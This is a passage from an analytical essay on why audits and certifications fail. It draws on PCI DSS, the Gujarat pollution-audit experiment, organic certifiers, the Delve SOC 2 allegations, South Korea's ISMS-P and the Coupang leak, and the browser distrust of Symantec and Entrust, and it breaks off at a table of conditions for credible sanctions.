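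The FTC questioned only nine of the 346 assessors the Council listed at the time, and Trustwave was not among them. Dissent (2016) noted the total in *FTC To Study Credit Card Industry Data Security Auditing* and asked how the FTC had chosen the nine. Their answers would have shown how often assessors refuse to pass a client, but the FTC does not seem to have published the results. Neither the Council nor the card networks appear to publish that figure.

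Assessors commonly let a company fix problems before they complete the report, so a pass rate close to 100% could have meant that they were lenient or that they found many failures and had them corrected. The sample reports might have helped to show which was true.

### The current version

The Council replaced the old standard with version 4.0 in March 2024, and since the end of that year version 4.0.1 has been the only one in force. According to Verizon, companies had until 31 March 2025 to meet all the new requirements. Current attestations refer to the new version, such as the one SAP (2026) published for its digital payments software, signed on 12 March 2026.

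Online shops must now also keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages, authorise each one and watch for changes. These scripts are small programs, often written by other companies for advertising or for measuring traffic. Thieves tamper with them to copy card numbers as customers type, and one such attack on an airline in 2018 affected 380,000 transactions.

The new version also puts more weight on whether controls keep working after the assessment. In 2024, Verizon thought it was too early to tell whether this would help. Its figures end with the old version, so they cannot show whether companies now stay compliant for longer.

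The Council also dropped a change that would have made assessments more informative. The first reporting forms for version 4.0 let assessors mark a requirement as "In Place with Remediation" if the company had failed it but corrected the failure before the assessment ended. The Council removed the option after feedback, according to Wolf & Company's *PCI SSC Eliminates "In Place With Remediation"*. A requirement that a company met all year now gets the same mark as one it met only after the assessor found a failure. In an ISO audit, by contrast, the auditor must record a nonconformity even if the company corrects it immediately.

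Annual assessments still encourage companies to prepare for the test and relax afterwards. *Beyond PCI*, a presentation by Breat, a Verizon consultant, calls this the "peak and valley" pattern and warns that it gives an illusion of security. It also shows that the share of all data breaches involving a third party rose from 15% to 30% in a year, according to Verizon's 2025 figures. Target's attackers had also got in through a contractor.

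Companies with valid security certificates still suffer breaches, as several in South Korea did in 2025. Such cases are hard to count among merchants under PCI DSS because the card networks don't publish which merchants have passed. After a breach, the public usually has only the merchant's word that it was compliant.

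## Do auditors go easy on the firms that pay them?

Target hired the assessor that passed it, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland. Hospitals, organic farms and valve makers also choose and pay the bodies that inspect them, and they can usually switch. An auditor who records a serious failure therefore risks losing the client's fee to a competitor.

Defenders of this arrangement reply that auditors have a reputation to protect. The political scientist David Carter argues in *How the United States Regulates Organic Foods Effectively* that lost consumer confidence means lower sales, fewer organic producers and fewer clients for certifiers, so everyone in the business gains from protecting the label. But American certifiers all share one label, so a certifier that passes a failing farm keeps the whole fee while the damage to the label is spread over dozens of competitors.

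### When reputation should be enough

Suppose an auditor finds that a client is failing. If it reports the failure and the client leaves, it loses the profit it would have made from that client in later years, V. If it passes the client, it loses nothing unless the failure comes to light. Call the chance of that p, and call L what the auditor would then lose in other business, fines and lawsuits. An auditor who cared only about money would pass the client whenever

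V > p × L.

A client that brings in $2,000 of profit a year for ten years is worth $20,000 to its auditor. If a scandal would cost the auditor $1 million, going easy on that client to keep it is profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 2%. Most auditors care about more than money, and some clients stay after a bad report, so this calculation exaggerates the temptation.

Concern for their reputation should keep auditors strict where failures surface quickly and outsiders can see who passed the failing firm. Card breaches surface quickly, but the card networks keep the assessors' names secret, so outsiders can't judge Trustwave's record. L is also small if the bodies that supervise auditors rarely punish them, and judging by ANAB's list of suspended certifiers, a lenient certifier has little to fear. V is larger when one client provides a large part of an auditor's income.

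An auditor can also profit from being known as lenient. A factory that needs a certificate only to enter a tender would rather hire an auditor who asks few questions. A strict auditor attracts only clients that benefit from strictness, for example because their customers know which certifiers are thorough.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The firm sent the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

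The scheme barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and limited each team to 15 plants a year. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Interviewees said a plant could buy one for as little as $200. The average plant paid about $480, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

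Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year test of a different arrangement, which they ran with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

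- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat $900 per plant whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
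- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average was still $900.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the control group, where auditors had no reason to expect checks. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

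For particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas, auditors in the control group reported 7% of plants as above the limit, while the back-checkers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Of the back-check readings, 19% were in that range.

The next table covers all the pollutants, with figures calculated from the paper's estimates. A reading is the measurement of one pollutant at one plant.

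| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checkers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| False passes (the difference) | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Highest possible catch rate | 35% | 86% |

The last row assumes that every reading the auditors reported as over the limit was correct, so the true catch rates were probably lower. Under the old system, auditors missed or concealed at least 65% of the violations. The reform cut false passes by about 80%, but at plants in the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checkers'.

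Preparation for the auditor's visit can explain only a small part of the gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters properly that day, so some of the low readings in the control group may have been accurate when taken. But plants in the reformed group also knew the date, and most of the gap disappeared there.

The reform changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in 2010, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reformed system. These firms could report accurately, and did so much more often when the client was not choosing or paying them, although some psychologists had argued that auditors who are close to their clients cannot be impartial even if they try.

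### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a survey measured emissions at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the control group. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Water pollution fell the most, while the drop in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

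The share of readings within the limit was 57% in the control group and only about three points higher in the reformed group, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which did not necessarily get below the limit.

The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in more than 70%. Better auditing made all the plants in the reformed group more likely to be caught, but mainly those the regulator was likely to act against responded.

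The reform's benefits probably exceeded its costs. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced benefits worth about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They call these numbers tentative, and their cost estimate omits the running costs of the new equipment.

### Why the four changes cannot be separated

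Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks and the accuracy pay each contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more plants.

They also doubted that the parts would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would keep choosing lenient ones. If back-checks were the only change, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors too little money to take the samples. Higher fees without checks would let them keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

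Two findings give some indirect evidence about the separate parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell through most of 2009, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation in early 2010, just when accuracy pay began. Since no plants had the other three changes without accuracy pay, something else that happened at the same time could have caused the jump. The back-checks also seem to have mattered. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at plants in the control group as well, presumably because they realised they could be checked there.

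In a related study, the same economists found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a record of accuracy could charge higher prices even under the old system, but the value of a good reputation clearly did not outweigh the incentive to please the client who paid them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), another of their studies, reports an experiment in which the regulator doubled its own inspections of some plants. Compliance rose only slightly, partly because inspectors sent to randomly chosen plants found fewer extreme polluters than those sent where the regulator expected trouble.

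The Gujarat audit experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might in time have learned to collude with the back-checkers. It also dealt with pollution, which a second person can measure with the same instrument. No instrument can settle a disagreement between two auditors about whether a firm takes its internal audits seriously. A lenient judgement is easier to defend than an invented number, so the client's influence may be harder to remove from management-system audits than it was from the pollution audits in Gujarat.

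### Factory inspections and credit ratings

Studies of other industries are observational and did not assign auditors at random. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

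The finding on payment is consistent with a conflict of interest, but factories that pay for their own audits may also be better run than those whose customers pay. The finding on repeat visits suggests that auditors become more lenient as they get to know a factory, whoever pays. Rotating auditors is a common remedy, and three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission once spoke in favour of making it compulsory for company accounts. But Gujarat's auditors passed plants that were over the limit even with rotation. If the client chooses the new auditor, that auditor has the same reason to please the client as the previous one did.

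Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a company is to repay its debts, allow a cleaner comparison because two agencies often rate the same borrower. Most agencies charge the company that issues the debt, but some charge the investors who buy it. According to Duflo and colleagues, a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods alone would not explain that pattern.

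Another study from the same year, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams inside one rating agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans or bonds. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the size of the disagreement between them predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had the more accurate assessment but did not always use it in the ratings it sold. This gives reason to doubt that it is enough to separate auditors from decision-makers inside one firm, as the ISO rules require.

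### Do organic certifiers compete by being lenient?

When federal organic standards took effect in 2002, many observers feared that farmers would shop around for the least demanding certifier. Carter tested this by asking certified farmers across the country how strictly their certifiers interpreted the rules, how readily they imposed sanctions, whether they let farmers fix problems first, and how much help they gave. At the time, the United States had 48 certifiers, of which 20 were government bodies, 11 were nonprofits and 17 were for-profit companies.

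Farmers did not report that for-profit certifiers were more lenient than others, as might be expected if competition for fees made certifiers lenient. The only notable difference was that for-profit certifiers gave more information and assistance. Carter concluded that certifiers compete through their services rather than through leniency. For-profit certifiers offer extras such as gluten-free and fair-trade certification, while government ones mostly stick to organic inspections.

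This is only partly reassuring. State agencies also charge fees and can lose clients, so all three kinds of certifier might be equally lenient. Inspectors from one government certifier, the Texas Department of Agriculture, accepted farmers' answers without checking their records. Farmers also cannot easily judge how strict a certifier is, since most deal with only one at a time and have no way of knowing what an inspector overlooked. To measure the effect of competition, a researcher would have to compare certifiers in places with many rivals and places with few, or re-inspect the farms they certify.

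In developing countries, the audits that UNIDO's assessors doubted were concentrated among the clients of a few certifiers. So the average certifier may be reasonably strict while a few attract the clients who want an easy pass. Carter's comparison of averages for three broad types would not show such a pattern.

### The accusations against Delve

Companies that want a SOC 2 report on data security often buy a software tool that collects the audit evidence, and the tool's vendor may also recommend an accounting firm to act as auditor. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023 and backed by the investor Y Combinator, sold such a tool and advertised that AI made it the fastest.

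On 19 March 2026, by the timeline that Infinity Compliance (2026) reposted, an anonymous author published a long attack on the company. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, claimed to work for one of its clients and to have written the article with people at several others. Much of it relied on a spreadsheet of clients' audit reports that Delve had allegedly left open to the public. The main accusations, and the company's replies, were these:

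| Accusation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|
| Its software gave clients ready-made evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place | These were standard templates |
| It wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and accounting firms signed them without doing the work | It has never signed an audit report, and independent licensed firms issue them |
| It sent almost all its clients to a few audit firms | Clients can choose their auditor, and the firms in its network are widely used |
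| The leaked reports were nearly identical | Similar wording comes from standard industry templates |

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) gives figures for the last accusation. It cites an analysis of the leaked files, which found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared almost the same text, including its grammatical mistakes. All 259 Type II reports, which cover how controls worked over a period of months, contained the same conclusion from the auditor, with the same word missing.

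In a video on 3 April, Delve's founders called the disclosures "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", The Tech (2026) reported. They said the posts mixed invented claims with data taken out of context. On its website, Delve denied faking evidence.

Both sides accept that the reports resemble each other but disagree about why. Identical conclusions are weaker evidence than they look, because accountants' opinions follow standard wording, and a shared mistake shows only that somebody copied the text. Identical tests and sample sizes for very different companies would be harder to defend. The most serious accusation is DeepDelver's allegation that some conclusions existed before the period they covered had ended. If true, a template cannot explain that.

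The author is anonymous and has an interest in blaming Delve, since clients may themselves be liable for false security claims. DeepDelver admits that the author's company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The company had also bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, and for that Delve added an ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour test of the company's defences against hackers. Even if the whole $6,000 had paid for the test, that would have been only $30 an hour. In Gujarat, too, a price below the cost of the work was a sign that the work wasn't being done.

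If the accusations are true, the case adds a new form of payer conflict, in which an auditor depends on a single vendor for hundreds of clients. DeepDelver claimed that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients had gone to one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. An auditor with 300 such clients paying $20,000 each would risk losing $6 million, rather than one client's fee, because the vendor could move them all elsewhere. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, a blog that sides with the accuser.

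### What happened afterwards

Y Combinator and Delve parted ways. The start-ups Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve offered customers a free new audit and a free security test, and promised to label its templates more clearly and let customers see its conversations with auditors.

LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, also decided to have its controls audited again. Its chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would renew its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Vanta, another compliance platform, and was looking for independent auditors. He did not mention Delve or give a reason, so the announcement is not evidence that LiteLLM's earlier audits were unsound. Again, a software vendor was involved and the company was choosing its own auditor.

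The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2 reports. In February 2026, a month before the accusations appeared, accountants interviewed for the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026) warned that large numbers of poor reports could destroy confidence in all of them. They recommended reporting any firm that broke the standards to the state boards that license accountants.

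The institute's ethics guidance, published in April in the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026), lists arrangements with software vendors that threaten an auditor's independence, including heavy reliance on one vendor for clients, deadlines set by the vendor, and packages in which the vendor sets the audit fee. If no safeguard removes a serious threat, the accountant should turn down the work. The guidance also warns against promising a "clean audit" and against calling an auditor "AICPA-approved". Delve had offered its customers new audits by an "AICPA-accredited" firm.

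Later that month an AICPA vice president, Amy Pawlicki, discussed vendors that had "allegedly" promised clean opinions and drafted reports for uninvolved accountants to sign. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), she said that state law allows only licensed accountants to sign SOC 2 reports and that most firms do the work properly.

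The institute's main response has been to tighten peer review, in which other accountants check a firm's work. In May it warned reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a copied report can look fine on its own. If a firm finishes audits suspiciously fast, reviewers should compare several of its reports, often about five. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm did not do the work the standards require. Reviewers may then mark the reports as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews from 1 June.

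Comparing reports is an easy way to catch copying, and it would have quickly singled out the 494 leaked reports if they are genuine. But peer review covers only accountants who have enrolled in it. State authorities handle people who sign reports without a licence. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria that accountants use to judge a company's controls and is taking comments until mid-January, the Journal of Accountancy reports. These steps don't change who chooses and pays the auditor, and the AICPA hasn't named Delve in its statements.

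For ISO 27001 certificates, accreditation bodies are responsible for discipline instead. ANAB's *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud* cites an international rule that requires accreditation bodies to act on evidence that a certifier has committed fraud or hidden information. By late August, ANAB had not suspended any of the three firms that DeepDelver linked to Delve's audits (Accorp, Gradient and Glocert), but it may never have accredited them. The five most recent accreditation withdrawals that ANAB lists, dated February to July 2026, were all voluntary, and two followed acquisitions.

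## Is the threat of suspension believed?

An honest audit report changes little if the company expects to keep its certificate anyway. Gujarat's better audits, for example, mainly changed behaviour at the plants that the regulator was likely to shut down.

### When cheating pays

A company that cares only about money will follow a standard when

gain from cheating < chance of being caught × chance of being sanctioned once caught × cost of the sanction.

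The two chances correspond to the catch rate and the action rate, but the company acts on its own estimates of them, which may be wrong.

*Optimizing Inspection Strategies to Enforce Organic Farming Standards* (Lippert, Zorn and Dabbert, 2016) models when organic farms profit from cheating. Breaking a rule, for instance by using a banned pesticide, saves the average farm €800. A farm that gets caught loses €1,600 in future profits because it can't sell its produce as organic for a while. Cheating is therefore profitable unless the chance of losing those profits is above 50%. Adding a fine of €2,400 raises the total loss to €4,000 and lowers the threshold to 20%.

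The simulation covers 500 farms, of which 200 always follow the rule and 300 cheat whenever it pays. Costs vary from farm to farm, and each inspection costs €200. Without a fine, the best policy is to inspect about 74% of the farms in each period, which leaves 18 to 30 of them cheating. With the fine, the best inspection rate drops to about 25%. Around 60 farms then cheat, but the total damage, including the cost of inspections, falls from more than €75,000 to about €9,000. Part of that drop occurs because the model counts fines as a gain, although they only move money from farmers to someone else.

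The model generously assumes that inspectors always find the breach on a farm they visit and that a sanction always follows. If only one detected breach in five led to a sanction, a farm certain of being caught would expect to lose a fifth of €4,000, or €800. The average farm saves the same amount by cheating, so about half of the 300 opportunistic farms would cheat even if inspectors visited every farm in every period.

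Sanctions also hurt some organisations more than others. Lippert and colleagues exclude "hit and run" sellers, who pass off ordinary produce as organic and then leave the market, because they have no future organic profits to lose. Some ISO 9001 certificate holders also have little to lose. Most of the Portuguese firms that had lost their certificates said it hadn't harmed their performance, so suspension would be a weak threat to them however often failures were caught.

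Companies estimate the chance of a sanction from what they have experienced and heard. A certifier that suspends a client without telling anyone deters only that client. ISO audit findings are confidential and USDA's yearly sanction totals stop in 2022, so companies in either scheme have little to base an estimate on.

### When the sanction hurts whoever imposes it

Punishing a company, unlike threatening it, has downsides for the sanctioner, and by then the failure has already happened. The main remaining benefit is that other companies will take the next threat more seriously. If the downsides outweigh that benefit, the sanctioner will be tempted to back down. A company that foresees this can treat the chance of a sanction as close to zero, however strict the rules are.

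A certifier that withdraws a certificate loses the client's fee and may have to defend its decision in court. It also has to admit that it certified an organisation that didn't deserve it. Withdrawal can harm the public too. If Medicare stopped paying a town's only hospital, the patients would suffer along with the managers. Withdrawal also ends the certifier's access to the organisations that most need watching, because an organisation without a certificate no longer has to let auditors in.

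A harsher sanction can therefore deter less if it makes certifiers reluctant to impose it. If certifiers impose a €4,000 sanction for half of all recorded failures, a farm with a recorded failure expects to lose €2,000. If the scheme owner raises the sanction to €40,000 and certifiers then impose it in only one case out of 50, the expected loss falls to €800.

Organisations that can suspend a company often look for a milder option. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors, but let it keep handling payments and later relisted it. Almost half of the organic producers who appealed against a proposed sanction reached a settlement. These compromises may each be sensible, but companies learn to expect them.

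### Twenty-seven breaches and no withdrawals

South Korea has a national certificate for information security and privacy, called ISMS-P. The government created it in November 2018 by merging two older certificates, according to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, describes it as modelled on the ISO information-security standards. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) and the Financial Security Institute issue the certificate. A certification committee reviews the auditors' results before a company is certified, and the same committee must approve any withdrawal, which Korean law calls cancellation.

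Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that large online services, internet providers and data centres must hold at least the basic security certificate, ISMS. The certificate lasts three years, with a review each year. ISMS-P, the version that adds privacy, was voluntary.

By December 2025, 263 companies held an ISMS-P certificate and 27 of them had suffered data breaches, according to Asiae's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*. None had lost the certificate. At the 1.4% annual sanction rate of American organic certifiers, three or four companies would have lost theirs each year.

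A breach doesn't prove that a company was failing the standard, and some of the 27 breaches were small. But if each of the 27 had faced a one-in-ten chance of withdrawal, the probability that all of them would have kept their certificates is only about 6%. A certified company looking at this record in 2025 had good reason to put its own chance of withdrawal well below one in ten.

The certificate also made other punishments milder. Under the privacy law, efforts to protect personal data, including certification, can reduce a fine by up to 50% at one step of its calculation. The mobile operator SK Telecom did not get this reduction after its own data leak, because its certificate covered only its customer websites and membership scheme. In the model of organic farms, if the €2,400 fine were halved, the detection rate needed to deter the average farm would rise from 20% to 29%.

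Two features of the scheme help explain why nobody lost a certificate. Korean law lists four grounds for withdrawal: obtaining the certificate by fraud, refusing or obstructing follow-up checks, falling below the standard, and seriously breaking data-protection law. Only fraud makes withdrawal compulsory, and no rule defined "seriously", as 박 (2026) points out in *3755만명 개인정보 털린 쿠팡, 보안인증 박탈되나…9일 청문*. A PIPC official also told Asiae that, because the certificate was voluntary, the regulator had no clear next step after withdrawal, such as ordering the company to go through certification again. Withdrawal would have ended the annual reviews.

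The regulator showed the same preference for keeping companies inside the scheme when it dealt with KT, a telecoms company. It fined KT 53.98 billion won in July 2026 after a breach, and PIPC found malware on 38 of KT's servers. The regulator also called on KT to extend its ISMS-P certificate, which covered only some IT services, to its telecoms network. Extending the certificate brings auditors into the systems that failed, so it may well protect customers better than withdrawal would, but it doesn't make other companies fear losing their certificates.

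### The new criteria

Coupang, South Korea's dominant online retailer, disclosed a huge data leak in November 2025. On 29 December the science ministry and the PIPC agreed on stricter rules for withdrawing certificates, effective immediately. A certifier can now withdraw a certificate if the company refuses a follow-up check, fails to hand over documents or falsifies them. Withdrawal is the default when a violation of privacy law affects more than 10 million people, when a company breaks the law repeatedly, or when it acts deliberately or with gross negligence and the social impact is large.

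The new rules also make withdrawal less damaging for companies that the law requires to hold a certificate. Such a company would otherwise be breaking the law as soon as it lost its certificate. According to MLex's *South Korea sets tougher standards to revoke security, privacy certifications* (2025), it can't reapply for a year but pays no fine for being uncertified during that time. This weakens the threat in principle, but it also removes one reason for the committee not to withdraw a certificate, which probably matters more in a scheme that had never withdrawn one.

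A wider reform followed in April 2026. Shin & Kim report that from the second half of the year certifiers have clear grounds to withdraw a certificate when a company doesn't fix material deficiencies in time. From 2027, ISMS-P is due to become compulsory for major public systems, identity-verification services and large holders of personal data. Auditors will test systems on site and try to break into them, as well as read documents. The government also plans to assess how reliable the certifiers are and to consider the results when it allocates future audits.

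In September 2026, South Korea raised its maximum privacy fine from 3% to 10% of revenue for some cases, including breaches that affect 10 million people or more, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in South Korea*. If certified companies can still get a discount on fines, losing the certificate would now hurt a large company more.

### Coupang

Coupang first obtained an ISMS-P certificate in March 2021, covering all its shopping and delivery services, and renewed it in March 2024. It has had four leaks since first being certified, including the one it disclosed in November 2025. The PIPC's final count for that leak was about 37.55 million people, including 33.22 million members and at least 4.33 million others whose details were in members' delivery address books. The stolen data included names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses.

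The cause was basic mishandling of the secret signing keys that Coupang's systems used to confirm that a login was genuine. Anyone with a key could forge a login. Asiae's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine* reports the PIPC's finding that employees could read the keys in plain text even when their work didn't require it. The hacker had had access to the keys, and Coupang didn't promptly replace them after he or she left the company in December 2024, nine months after Coupang renewed its certificate.

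In February 2026, a joint team of government and private investigators concluded that Coupang fell short of the certification standard on separation of duties and encryption key management. Falling below the standard is one of the four legal grounds for withdrawing certification. The government said at the time that it normally asks for corrections first, then issues a formal order, and starts withdrawal only if the company still hasn't complied.

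In June the PIPC fined Coupang 624.7 billion won (about $409 million), its largest ever. Of this, 423.6 billion was for the leak and 201.1 billion for collecting records of people's activity on other companies' websites without consent. The total was 1.4% of Coupang's 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters calculation in China Daily's *South Korea fines Coupang $409m in country's largest data breach penalty* (2026). The commission also found that Coupang had deleted some records despite an order to preserve them, and planned to file a criminal complaint, according to 안 (2026), in *'대규모 개인정보 유출' 쿠팡, 과징금 6247억 철퇴⋯"법과 원칙 따라 처분" [일문일답]*.

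After Coupang sued, the Seoul Administrative Court refused on 5 November to suspend the 423.6 billion won fine while the case continues, because any harm from paying it could be repaired (Yoon, *Court rejects Coupang's request to suspend execution of breach-related penalty*, 2026). It did put a 30-day pause on the PIPC's orders to improve data protection. The next day, a different panel of the same court suspended the 201.1 billion won fine until 30 days after the first verdict because paying it could do irrecoverable damage, according to The Korea Times' *Court suspends $147.74 mil. fine imposed on Coupang* (2026).

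The case has also caused the government diplomatic trouble. Coupang's parent company is listed in New York, and some American officials and members of Congress asked whether South Korea was treating it unfairly. The US Trade Representative, who can propose tariffs against unfair foreign practices, has a case file on the dispute. *Korea privacy chief vows to fight SK Telecom suit* (Lee, 2026), an exhibit in that file, reports that the head of the PIPC promised to investigate Coupang without regard to nationality. The PIPC went ahead with the fine anyway, so political pressure alone can't explain why the certificate stayed in place for so long.

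As of 5 December 2026, KISA had told Coupang that it would hold a hearing on 9 December about withdrawing the company's certification. That is more than a year after Coupang disclosed the leak and about ten months after investigators found it below the standard. The hearing will be closed to the public, and the certification committee will decide afterwards. KISA would publish a withdrawal in the official gazette or on its website, according to 안 (2026), in *[단독] 초유의 제재 나오나⋯쿠팡 ISMS-P 인증취소 절차 돌입*. A withdrawal would be the first since the scheme began in 2018.

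The new criteria point towards withdrawal, since the leak affected almost four times as many people as the threshold and was Coupang's fourth. But the leak happened before the government adopted them, and the PIPC has left the committee to decide whether they apply.

Coupang wouldn't lose much if its certificate were withdrawn. It could no longer display the certification mark, advertise the certificate or use it to reduce fines for later violations. If Coupang has a one-in-ten chance of another fine as large as the one for the leak before it is recertified, and a certificate would have halved that fine, losing the certificate would cost it about 21 billion won on average. That is 0.06% of its annual sales and a twentieth of the fine it is already contesting. Withdrawal would also end the certificate only about three months before it expires in March 2027, though it might make renewal harder.

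Investors reacted far more strongly to the leak and the disputes that followed. By late September 2026, Coupang's shares had fallen 50.7% since the disclosure (Lee, 2026, *Coupang's Korean dominance*). Weak earnings contributed to the fall, though the leak may have caused some of that weakness.

If the committee withdraws the certificate, other companies should raise their estimate of the risk of losing theirs, but only slightly. It would be one withdrawal among at least 27 certified companies that suffered breaches, and it would come in by far the largest case, after a national scandal. A company with 50,000 customers would learn little from it about its own risk, and more from a withdrawal for an ordinary failure found at an annual review.

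### How browsers drop a certificate authority

Makers of web browsers have removed large companies from their lists of trusted certificate authorities several times, even though each removal risked breaking websites for their own users. A certificate here is a small digital file that a website needs to offer a secure connection, and it confirms that the site controls its address. Certificate authorities are the companies that issue these files. If a site's certificate comes from an authority that is not on the browser's list, visitors see a full-page warning.

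The authorities are in a similar position to the certified organisations in other schemes. They must follow detailed rules about whom they issue certificates to and how fast they cancel faulty ones, and they pay accounting firms to audit them every year. The browser makers decide whether they stay on the list.

Symantec was one of the largest authorities. In 2015 Google caught it issuing test certificates for google.com without permission, and required it to record all new certificates in public logs from June 2016. In January 2017 a researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched public logs and reported more certificates that Symantec should never have issued. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and said only 127 certificates were affected.

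Google could have removed Symantec from its list overnight, but a large part of the secure web would have shown warnings until the owners of the sites found another supplier. It set dates instead:

- From 1 December 2017, any new certificate from Symantec's old systems would stop working in a later version of Google's browser, Chrome.
- In April 2018, Chrome 66 stopped accepting certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, when the compulsory logging began.
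- In October 2018, Chrome 70 stopped accepting the rest.

Website owners had more than a year after the plan's announcement to replace the last group of certificates, and many could do so at their next routine renewal. Symantec agreed in August 2017 to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which issued the replacements from its own systems.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, planned to take the last step at the same time as Google. In October 2018 it postponed the change by one version, or several weeks, to December, explaining that more than 1% of the million most popular websites were still using the old certificates. It then enforced the new deadline.

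Entrust, a smaller authority, lost its trusted status in 2024. That spring it had been slow to cancel about 26,000 certificates with a formal defect, a missing link to a policy document. The rules required cancellation within five days, but Entrust was reluctant to impose a sanction that would disrupt its paying customers. In June Google announced that it had lost confidence in the company, citing several years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, but no attack on users.

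This time the cut-off date protected existing users almost completely. Chrome rejected only Entrust certificates issued from 12 November 2024 onwards. Older ones kept working until they expired, and certificates then lasted at most 398 days. Mozilla's cut-off date was the end of November. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another certificate authority, Sectigo, in early 2025.

A cut-off based on the date of issue works only if nobody can fake the date. In 2016 Mozilla found that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign was backdating certificates to avoid a rule change. For Entrust, Google used the timestamps in public logs, which outsiders run.

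### Why browser makers could act

A browser maker can change its list of trusted authorities without anyone's approval, and most users receive the change automatically in a software update. It doesn't depend on fees from the authorities it judges. The evidence is largely public, so a company like Symantec can dispute the interpretation but can't keep the faulty certificates secret. A website whose authority is removed from the list can buy a certificate from another authority, or get one free from the non-profit Let's Encrypt, often within minutes.

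A browser maker risks losing users if it blocks a popular site and other browsers don't. Google and Mozilla reduced this risk by acting on similar dates. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so competitors have reason to ask whether it judges them fairly. Mozilla, which doesn't run one, reached the same verdict on both companies.

The threat still didn't keep every authority careful. Entrust saw Symantec lose its business, but missed its own deadlines a few years later. It may have thought its failures were too minor to matter, or it may have been badly organised. A credible threat works on companies that weigh up the consequences, but it doesn't prevent failures that happen because nobody thought about them.

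### Conditions for a credible threat

The differences between the Korean certificate and the browser makers' lists suggest four conditions under which companies should expect a sanction.

| Condition | Korean ISMS-P certificate | Browser makers' lists |
|---|---|---|
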